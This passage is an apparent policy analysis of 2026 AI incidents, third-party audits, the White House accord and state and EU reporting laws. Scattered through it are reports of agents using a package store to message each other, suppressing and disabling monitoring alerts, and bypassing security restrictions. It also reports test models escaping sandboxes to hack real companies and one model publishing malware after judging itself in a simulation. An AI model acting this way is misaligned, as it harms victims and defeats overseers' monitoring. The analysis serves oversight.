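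A principle like this takes effect only once somebody recognises an event and reports it. On 27 June OpenAI's staff knew that agents were using the package store to communicate. Applying the new principle would have given them good reason to tell someone outside the test team. But if they had thought the episode was routine, the principle would not have helped, and no outsider could have known about that judgement. OpenAI also wrote the framework and can change it.

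In early October, OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This later disclosure is encouraging because outsiders would have struggled to discover the problem on their own. Unlike the wiki, OpenAI's internal systems were not open to the public.

### The review of OpenAI's internal monitoring

By then two outside researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood, had examined OpenAI's monitoring in a pilot that ran from 21 July to 11 August. They could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site, and they worked on its devices, which never left the building. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes what they found.

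The most serious weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. The researchers also found that OpenAI's coding agents might be able to get around security restrictions and act with all of the user's permissions. In both cases the safeguard existed but had a gap, which a check that it was switched on would have missed. The researchers found the gaps because they could read and test the code.

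OpenAI received a 61-page report. On 22 October the public got a broad summary, which OpenAI had the right to redact. Unlike in some earlier reviews, the researchers couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, so readers can't tell whether the published weaknesses were the worst ones. A full account could help someone evade the monitors, which is a reason to withhold the method, but it doesn't explain why the researchers couldn't disclose that they had withheld something. They said they expected more transparency in future reviews.

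OpenAI told the researchers that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, which protect its released products. The researchers had not verified this. The claim also doesn't cover the research environment where the Hugging Face attack began, because the production safeguards weren't running there. A complete re-audit would need to include weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems.

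The conclusions were about three months old when they became public. The researchers assessed the monitoring as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. OpenAI said the findings had helped strengthen its safeguards and would shape future work with outside evaluators.

### Four assessors with different terms

In September, after Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised such evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). On 16 November OpenAI named the first four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, and two AI research companies, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI said the agreements also supported its commitments under the White House accord.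 Mowshowitz quotes many of the agreements' terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it can see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Four months; OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to |
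| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) | Versions of the model from that run, with training, test and monitoring records | One training run; a broader review of monitoring still needs agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | How good and how complete OpenAI's alignment tests are | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents and some researchers | Six weeks; no publication of results about models used only inside OpenAI |
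| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, to find and correct faults | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

Apollo's work comes closest to an audit because it starts from four claims it can check. OpenAI's training should not have rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, strong tests should not bring out such behaviour, models should not have tried it during internal use, and any reasoning behind it should be detectable. Six people from Apollo will work on these claims and publish two reports, which will also list the questions they couldn't assess. Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests rather than its models, which is also useful because OpenAI might otherwise rely on a good score from a test that misses the problem.

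Goodfire has the weakest claim to be an outside checker, because its main job is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing such an offer would show some independence, but Goodfire would still need to be careful when assessing a company that had considered buying it.

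Apollo's redaction terms are better than the monitoring pilot's. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it, whereas in financial reporting the auditor does the attesting. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that a monitor was off for a month. If the logs confirm it, Apollo can publish the finding. If nobody kept logs, as with Anthropic's missing filter, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to attest to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but it can't publish the engineer's account. OpenAI has no audit opinion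 to lose by declining and risks only an awkward paragraph in a report, although that paragraph could still do some damage if it explains the refusal well.

The rule protects OpenAI from having rumours published, and an employee may well misremember. But in the Hugging Face case, staff knew in late May and again in late June that agents were sending each other messages, while the leaders responsible for responding didn't understand what this meant. An assessor who talked to both groups might have made the connection.

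If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with them. Von Arx objected to this, and to assessors being unable to read Slack, the messaging service where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. She told the station that employees "help you find your blind spots". She thought only two of the four assessors would be able to talk to employees at all.

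Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also objected. One, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised them much more. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's ostensible reason for firing the three was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Fair or not, the firings may make employees hesitate to talk to Apollo.

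METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that OpenAI can often approve the individual members of the assessors' teams.

OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and can use a set process to request a company statement about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use. Reuters reported that AI companies also worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. That worry is reasonable, since the same few organisations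 assess several competing developers.

These are good arguments for starting small, but they aren't evidence that OpenAI has kept Altman's promise. An employee can usually read the company's messages and talk to colleagues without asking for permission, and the NRC's resident inspectors have unfettered access by law. Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Even perfect access to models and training data wouldn't be enough for them to judge whether somebody should have stopped the test on 27 June.

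### California's allegations and OpenAI's reply

State governments had been asking OpenAI for information since the summer. A coalition of state attorneys general demanded more transparency (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the start of October (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

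On 16 November Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The state alleges that OpenAI broke consumer protection law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems. It also alleges that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance. The state wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits made through any misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

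Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK stresses that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The figure doesn't show how many affected anyone outside OpenAI.

The state also accuses OpenAI of holding back information. Its complaint says the full extent of the problem is unknown because of the company's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations," according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta's office said OpenAI had not answered "detailed questions" about the incidents, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). However, neither of the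 state's two legal claims is for obstructing the investigation.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He described OpenAI's detailed technical report, the independent report and the company's stronger safeguards as part of an "extensive and transparent effort" since the attack. He said OpenAI would keep working constructively with Bonta's office. When the subpoena arrived in October, he had said the company had notified affected organisations.

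No court has ruled on any of this. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. In its own report, OpenAI largely concedes that it missed some. The state also alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards, which depends on what its managers knew. OpenAI doesn't concede this in the report, which describes leaders who failed to see the significance of what their staff had found.

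### Whether the lawsuit will discourage disclosure

Much of the evidence in the lawsuit comes from OpenAI itself. The state cites the 80 incidents OpenAI reported to it, the October disclosure about agents disabling monitors, and a research report in which OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at another developer might conclude that it is safest to write down and publish less. Similarly, Rice and her colleagues found that listed companies were more likely to face penalties if they had reported their weak controls in advance.

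The effect should depend on how likely the failure is to be discovered. OpenAI had little chance of hiding its role in the Hugging Face attack, because the victim had found the name of an OpenAI server while investigating. If a monitor fails inside the company and harms no outsider, the chance of discovery may be very low. A developer that cares only about cost would then stay silent, like the company with the leaking treatment tank. A lawsuit that makes disclosure more expensive gives such a developer more reason to stay silent, unless concealment also becomes more expensive.

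California's claim about misleading statements concerns the difference between what OpenAI told the public about its testing and what it knew. If the state wins on that claim, a developer that advertises strict controls while hiding failures of those controls will face a greater risk. But developers could respond by making fewer promises, which would leave outside auditors with fewer claims to check.

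The fixed penalties are small. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, they would total $200,000 for each defendant, though it could count violations differently. Having to surrender profits and comply with a court order could matter far more. A court order could also set rules on what OpenAI must report, which the company wouldn't be free to rewrite as it can its own framework.

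## What AI developers have promised and what the law requires

Frontier developers' current obligations come from a one-page accord that six companies signed at the White House and from a few state and European laws. The accord promises outside audits but doesn't require a company to tell the auditor about failures it knows of. The laws require developers to report incidents to governments, but in most cases only after a failure has caused serious harm. Developers therefore mostly don't have to disclose a broken filter that isn't known to have harmed anyone. California's lawsuit may eventually lead a judge to set rules on what OpenAI must report.

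### The four layers of the White House accord

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord on 29 September 2026. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon also train large models, so the accord doesn't cover the whole industry.

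The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces most of the accord's text. The first layer is internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended during training and deployment. These controls should address areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models don't hack into systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* connects the wording on hacking to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed.

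The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls. The fourth is a committee of independent directors that receives reports from the staff running the controls, the internal team and the external auditor. For a biological-weapons filter, engineers would run the filter, a separate team would check that it is on, an outsider would check it again, and the directors would hear from all of them.

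An important strength of the accord is that it covers training. If it were limited to released products, it would not have applied when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

The third layer requires the auditor to assess only whether controls are "operating as intended", which in accounting terms is a test of operation but not of design. If engineers deliberately built the filter to skip one group of customers, it would be operating as intended while letting dangerous requests through. An auditor could argue that the filter was really intended to stop those requests, but the company could disagree, and the accord provides no way to resolve the disagreement.

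### What the accord leaves open

The accord has no equivalent of the letter in which a listed company's management tells its auditor about every deficiency it has found. An AI developer that didn't tell its auditor about a failed monitor would break no specific term, even if the omission later led the auditor to a favourable conclusion. The auditor would report to the directors, but it couldn't tell them about a failure it didn't know about.

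Companies have to fix the problems they identify, and the internal team and the directors are responsible for making sure they do. But nobody outside the company has to check the fixes. Companies also don't have to publish the auditor's findings or send them to the government, so a damning report might reach only a few directors.

The accord imposes no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, as The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains. It also sets no detailed standards for what auditors must test. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method.

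A broken promise could still have legal consequences. If a company told customers that an outside auditor had checked its filter when none had, a regulator could accuse it of deceiving them. The FTC's case against Facebook began with allegations of this kind, and California makes a similar claim against OpenAI. But the company's statement must be specific enough to be false, so a promise of "robust" controls is harder to challenge.

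Desai, whose firm sells AI audits, objects that the accord does not specify who is qualified to assess a developer, what makes an assessor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality, for example if one hired a firm that helped design the controls under review and the other hired an unconnected firm. She wants assessors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose commercial relationships before work begins, and explain their methods, and she wants independent checks on their work.

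Strict requirements could favour accredited firms such as Desai's and exclude small research organisations that know a great deal about models but little about formal auditing. She partly anticipates this by arguing that technical evaluators and assurance professionals are both necessary, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. Her objection holds up despite her interest in it, because anyone can read the text and see the gap.

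### The case for starting with voluntary checks

Among the signatories, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a start" that the whole industry could agree on, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has argued for slowing frontier development, also described it as only a start. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) contrasts this with David Sacks, a Trump adviser, who presented the companies as having accepted responsibility for safety.

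There are good reasons to begin with voluntary commitments. Six competitors can sign a one-page commitment in an afternoon, while a law may take years. Developers also know things about their models that regulators don't, and The National Law Review warns that rules prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete. For example, a law that specified how a filter should recognise dangerous requests in 2026 might be useless by 2028.

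This argument is much weaker for the procedural gaps. A duty to tell the auditor about known failures doesn't become obsolete when models improve, and neither does a rule that someone outside the company must check a repair. The companies could have promised both in September without waiting for anyone to settle a technical question.

Many of the companies in the White House's AI Responsibility Accord had already made voluntary safety commitments to President Biden in July and September 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The new accord raises the possibility of turning its measures into law but sets no date or condition for doing so.

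The signatories have promised to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices, which could fill some of the gaps. But the law firm Crowell & Moring notes that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued developers for allegedly coordinating to "pace" AI development. An agreement among competitors on how to report a control failure seems much easier to defend than an agreement to release models more slowly, but lawyers worried about antitrust claims may still keep the standards vague. Having a government body run the process could reduce that risk.

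### Deadlines in December and January

On 3 December 2026 the White House set dates for parts of the accord after a meeting with the signatories. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, attended in its place. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to set minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have their board committees meet to review compliance.

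These dates make it easier to tell whether a company has acted, but their order is awkward because companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor hired early could help write better standards, but would then be assessing the company against the auditor's own advice. The phrase "minimum internal standards" also suggests that each company can write its own.

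Anthropic made its largest known arrangement for outside evaluation before it signed the accord. RTTNews' *Anthropic, Accenture Partner To Advance Independent AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI unit, leads the work, which includes testing safeguards and attacking models to find weaknesses. Its embedded evaluators are to have access similar to employees', including a view of training and deployment decisions.

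That kind of access would suit the accord's third layer well, but Accenture's evaluators will find it harder to be blunt about a company that is investing alongside Accenture on this scale. Anthropic has suggested that funding might eventually come from pooled industry money or government-backed schemes, which would make each evaluator less financially dependent on the developer it evaluates. Anthropic has also worked with METR, though it does not appear to have said which outside body, if any, will be its auditor under the accord.

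OpenAI says its agreements with four embedded assessors support its commitments under the accord. But none of the four will check whether OpenAI's controls as a whole are operating as intended, so the agreements probably do not satisfy the third layer unless OpenAI appoints another assessor.

Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI do not appear to have publicly named an external auditor under the accord by 4 December. Meta has agreed to an auditor in its settlement over teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram, but that auditor won't examine frontier models. The other companies may have appointed auditors privately, since the deadlines announced in December reportedly require them to hire an auditor but not to publish the name.

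The administration is also preparing a report on AI's risks and opportunities. Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October and gave it 120 days to write the report, according to Crowell & Moring, so it is due around the start of February 2027. The force's leaders include FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson. The first board committees should have met before the report is due, so the force could ask them what their auditors told them.

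### What developers must report in California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since 2 August 2026. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet the AI Act's requirements.

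| Rule | What a developer must report | To whom, and how fast | Outside checks | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No compulsory audit | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Similar incidents | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | No compulsory audit | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
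| EU AI Act | Serious incidents and possible corrections | The EU's AI Office, "without undue delay" | No routine outside audit, but the Commission can evaluate a model | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents, plus material changes to the developer's case that a model's risks are acceptable | The AI Office, with first reports due in 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | Outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions | Through the AI Act |

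SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two are death or bodily injury caused by unauthorised access to a model's weights or by loss of control of a model. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth doesn't require harm. A developer must report a model that deceives the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

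So a model that deceptively switched off its own monitor might trigger a report even if nobody was hurt, but an engineer who switched it off by accident would not, although the monitor would be equally useless.

SB 53 also makes a developer's own promises enforceable. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the change and their reasons within 30 days. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply with the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. California's attorney general can seek a penalty for violations of any of these rules.

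California's law is enforceable, unlike the White House accord, but each company still writes its own framework. If a company commits only to "appropriate" filtering, the attorney general has to prove that the filtering was inappropriate.

The state penalties are also small. If the chance of detection is 5%, a $1 million fine has, in purely financial terms, an expected cost of $50,000, which may be less than the cost of legal advice on whether to report. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine would be $600 million, with an expected cost of $30 million at the same chance of detection. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order the developer to withdraw it, which may matter more than either fine.

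SB 53 protects employees who report dangers to the authorities if their work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor at an outside vendor who noticed that a filter wasn't working would probably not be protected. The law also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

New York's legislature originally defined incidents more broadly. The bill it passed in June 2025 would have required developers to report a critical failure of technical or administrative controls if the failure gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. After negotiations with the governor, amendments in early 2026 brought the act's definitions close to California's. Developers argued, correctly, that matching rules would be easier to follow, but the amendments removed the wording that best fits a control failure with no known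 victim.

The European code comes closest to requiring disclosure of such failures. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Under the safety chapter, a developer sends the AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers a model's risks acceptable. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification. The code's examples of such developments include near misses.

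The code also requires outside evaluators to have relevant expertise and technical skill, which partly addresses Desai's objection to the White House accord. But these evaluators assess the model, not whether the company's controls ran all year. A developer can go without outside evaluators if it shows that the model is similarly safe to an earlier one, or if it searches early and finds nobody suitable. Neither the code nor SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives evaluators a right to a list of all the control failures that management knows about.

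### Rules for auditors, and bills in Congress

Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to undergo annual outside audits from 2028, making Illinois the first state to turn the accord's third layer into a legal duty. With a fixed annual audit, a developer could not wait until it expected a good result, as a listed company can with an accounting re-audit.

How much auditors find will depend on the criteria for these audits and on what management has to tell them. A developer with a gap like Anthropic's could pass an audit against its own framework if that framework didn't mention contractors.

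California has also moved to regulate auditors. Crowell & Moring describe laws, signed in autumn 2026, that create a process for validating AI auditors. The laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, began as bills in 2025. An early version of AB 1405 required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let people report misconduct by them. SB 813 began as a voluntary scheme in which state-approved private bodies would certify developers' AI models.

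Neither of those drafts would have required a frontier developer to hire an auditor or to tell one about its failures. A validation process could still help companies that want to keep the White House promise, because they could choose an auditor the state had checked. It would also give customers a way to tell serious auditors from those that issue certificates without a proper audit.

Several related proposals are before Congress. According to Crowell & Moring's summary, the FRONTIER Act covers internal risk management, corporate governance and independent third-party evaluation. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers of advanced models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme, and the VET AI Act would have the government develop voluntary guidelines for outside assessors. Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027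 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced in the next one.

### Would Anthropic have had to report its missing filter?

Anthropic's biological-weapons filter did not run on its contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026, and the company told the public in August. No court or regulator has ruled on whether any law required it to report the gap, so the answers below are interpretations of the rules' wording.

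| Rule | In force during the gap? | Was the gap reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | From 1 January 2026 | Probably not as an incident, though it may have breached Anthropic's framework |
| RAISE Act | No | No, and probably not if it happened again in 2027 |
| Illinois' audit requirement | No, audits start in 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes, but without fines until August 2026 | Probably not as a serious incident |
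| EU code of practice | Yes, for companies that signed | Quite possibly, through an updated Model Report |
| White House accord | No, signed in September 2026 | At most to the auditor and directors |

The gap fits none of the four kinds of incident that SB 53 requires developers to report, so the 15-day reporting deadline did not apply. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and nobody obtained model weights through the gap. The model did not deceive anyone, since the gap arose because a staff member misused a setting or failed to notice what it did.

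The duty to follow a published framework is a more promising basis for a case. The vendors' weak vetting of contractors may have breached Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, but a case would depend on the wording of a separate framework that the company published in December 2025 to comply with SB 53. The law also wouldn't apply retroactively to the gap's first seven months.

Anthropic could rely on the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith to defend its February 2026 report, which might look misleading because it rated the risk as "very low". The company hadn't considered its human-feedback platforms when it wrote the report. After April, it could no longer have claimed ignorance. If it had then told customers that the filter had always covered all traffic, it would have taken a real legal risk. SB 53 may therefore discourage a company from repeating a false reassurance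 without requiring it to announce that the first one was wrong.

If the same gap opened in New York in 2027, the result would probably be the same as in California. The legislature's June 2025 wording would have led to a different result, because a filter missing for eleven months is arguably a critical failure of a technical control. Anthropic itself raised its estimate of the past risk to "low" after finding the gap. On that reading, the company would have had about three days to tell the state, rather than four months to tell the public. Anthropic could have replied that the risk was still low and that it had found no evidence of dangerous misuse.

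The EU's definition of a serious incident covers outcomes such as death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. As far as anyone knows, the gap led to none of these. The duty to update a Model Report depends instead on the developer's safety argument. If Anthropic had already told the AI Office that a model's biological risks were acceptable partly because filters screened its traffic, the discovery in April gave it good reason to correct that argument.

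The duty may have applied only to newer models, such as Opus 4.6, because those already on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Anthropic could argue that the gap didn't materially undermine its case, since it still considered the risk low. It may also have sent an update that outsiders don't know about, because Model Reports go to the AI Office in confidence and the public gets a summary at most.

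Under the accord, Anthropic's directors would have learned of the gap if the internal team had recognised it as a problem. The external auditor might also have learned of it, but only if someone mentioned it or the auditor asked about contractors. The missing logs would have made the gap hard to find any other way.

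## What the cases share, where AI differs, and the proposed remedies

Auditors in older industries also depend on what their clients tell them, but most have outside backing, such as a legal duty on the client to disclose problems or a regulator that can keep a plant closed.

### The cases side by side

| | Who defines a failure | Must the company tell the outside checker? | Who chooses and pays the checker | Who verifies the repair | What concealment can cost |
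|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial reporting | Regulators, with a recognised control framework | Yes, every deficiency management finds | The company | The auditor, at the next annual audit or in an optional re-audit | The audit opinion, and possibly prosecution |
| Nuclear power | The regulator | Yes, within hours or 60 days | The regulator chooses, and operators pay through fees | The regulator, before a restart | Fines and a long shutdown |
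| Pollution audits in Gujarat | The law | The auditor takes its own readings | The plant; under the reform, a random draw and a central fund | The auditor, at later visits | Closure or loss of power, mainly for extreme pollution |
| Facebook's 2019 privacy order | The FTC, partly through Facebook's own terms | Yes, all material facts | Facebook, with FTC approval | The auditor, every two years | Penalties for breaching the order or signing a false certificate |
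| SOC 2 | An accounting body, but the company picks its controls | Yes, with a written confirmation | The company | The auditor, often a year later | Customers, if they find out |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A standards body, but the company picks its controls | Only if its ability to meet the standard is in doubt | The company | The certification body | The certificate |
| AI developers under the White House accord | The developer | No | The developer | The developer's internal team | Reputation, and possibly a lawsuit for deception |

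An outside definition of failure doesn't guarantee honest reports. Financial auditors, nuclear inspectors and the auditors in Gujarat all had one, yet they missed or ignored serious failures. In Gujarat, auditors became more honest once the researchers changed who hired, paid and re-checked them, even though the legal limits stayed the same. Facebook's second auditor was more critical than its first after the FTC had tightened the rules on disclosure and evidence, although Facebook still chose the auditor. So a regulator that can't yet define a failure in AI can still change who hires, pays and re-checks auditors, and can tighten the rules on disclosure and evidence.

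In most of these systems, companies lose little by concealing failures. Listed companies that hid weak controls were no more likely to be penalized than those that disclosed them, and a customer can't leave a supplier over a failure it never hears about. Only the NRC could stop a company from earning money until the agency had checked the repair. AI developers are among the least constrained on every measure compared.

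### One fault at a testing firm

In 2026, four developers had to decide what to disclose about the same fault at a supplier. The supplier, Irregular, is a start-up that builds simulated computer networks in which developers measure how well their models can hack. Its post-mortem, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, describes a scenario in which a model had to help a malicious employee get into a company's production database. The company was fictional, but its name matched the address of a real website, and the test machines had internet access. In a small fraction of runs, models attacked the real site.

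Anthropic found the problem in its own transcripts and told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular says it informed the developers concerned in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

Meta confirmed its case on 5 August. Earlier that day, The Information, a technology news site, had reported that Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into an unnamed company and altered its internal systems (The Straits Times, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*). Meta blamed Irregular's configuration and promised a "full retrospective" once it had the facts (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Meta does not appear to have published one.

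Google confirmed on 18 September, after a Wall Street Journal report, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. In one run, Gemini guessed a password at a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In two others, it searched the web for that name, found other companies' login details in public code repositories, and used them. Google said that Gemini stopped in all three cases after recognising that the systems were real, and that it had notified the three companies and the authorities.

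Google hadn't thought the break-ins warranted public disclosure. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google reasoned that the companies suffered no harm and that a model that stops once it understands what it is doing isn't misaligned. But the network was supposed to keep Gemini off the internet, and that control failed regardless of how the model behaved. A financial auditor would grade the failure by the harm it could have allowed, whatever the model did next. Kai Chen, who leads alignment work at OpenAI, told the Journal that a finding can be worth sharing even if it caused no harm, according to 凤凰网科技's *Gemini入侵三家公司，谷歌为何数月后才披露？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Journal's report.

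Irregular argues that the developers' disclosures concern one underlying issue and are "not materially separate incidents". Constantin (2026) largely accepts this in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, and reasonably concludes that the episode reveals more about how developers manage a supplier than about four models slipping out of control. But each victim had to deal with its own break-in. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, replied that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident", in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

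Woodward also complained that the post-mortem gives no dates for the repairs, no names of those responsible for them, and no criteria an outsider could use to verify them. It doesn't give a total number of incidents either. Irregular wrote that it had waited for all relevant customers to comment publicly, but The Record's report on the post named only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. This suggests that Google had not yet commented, in which case readers would have wrongly concluded that they had the full list.

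The UK AI Security Institute had shown that a fuller account was possible without giving attackers much help. In a report on unauthorised actions during its own tests, it named the models, counted the incidents, said when it detected them and promised an independent review.

### From failure to discovery to disclosure

| Failure | When it happened | When the developer found out | When the public found out |
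|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's missing filter | From May 2025 | April 2026, 11 months later | 14 August 2026, about four months later |
| Anthropic's first three break-ins | From April 2026 | 24 July, about three months after the earliest | 30 July, six days later |
| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July, nine days after it began | 21 July, the next day |
| OpenAI's agents on a German wiki | From May 2026 | Some weeks before September | 4 September |
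| Google's break-ins | May 2026 | Late July, two to three months later | 18 September, about seven weeks later |
| Meta's break-in | Probably May 2026 | Late July | 5 August, one to two weeks later |

Some of these dates are uncertain. Constantin places all the Irregular incidents in May, but Anthropic dates its earliest to April. According to 凤凰网科技, Irregular told Google about its break-ins in May, which would mean Google said nothing publicly for about four months. That report is probably wrong, because Anthropic wrote that neither it nor Irregular knew about the misconfiguration before July.

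In most of the cases with firm dates, discovering the failure took longer than disclosing it, and the developers couldn't rely on victims to alert them. Of the three organisations that Anthropic's models had entered, the two that Anthropic could initially reach hadn't noticed.

Disclosure was fastest when the developer expected others to find out anyway. Hugging Face had already announced the attack when OpenAI came forward, and Meta spoke on the day a news site published the story. Google, which was under no such pressure, stayed silent for seven weeks. The best counterexample is Anthropic, which disclosed one incident in six days although none of the victims it had reached had detected anything. However, Anthropic took four months to disclose the missing filter.

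The table can include only failures that became public, so typical delays may be much longer. For example, OpenAI later revealed that in May, before the Hugging Face attack, its agents had also hacked RubyGems, a community-run service for sharing software.

### Which differences defeat a point-in-time audit

Developers change their models and controls more often than most auditors visit. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of one major model release about every 110 days, or roughly three between annual audits. A test environment can also become unsafe without anyone changing it, for example if a stranger registers a website under the name of a fictional target. An audit result that was correct on its date can therefore become outdated sooner. Auditors can account for this by tying each finding to a specific version of the model and its surrounding software.

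A more fundamental problem is that a model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Anthropic's Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing a malicious software package would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026, and published the package. Anthropic stresses that its incidents were not a controlled experiment. Still, this one suggests that a model's belief that it is being tested can affect its behaviour, so another model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use.

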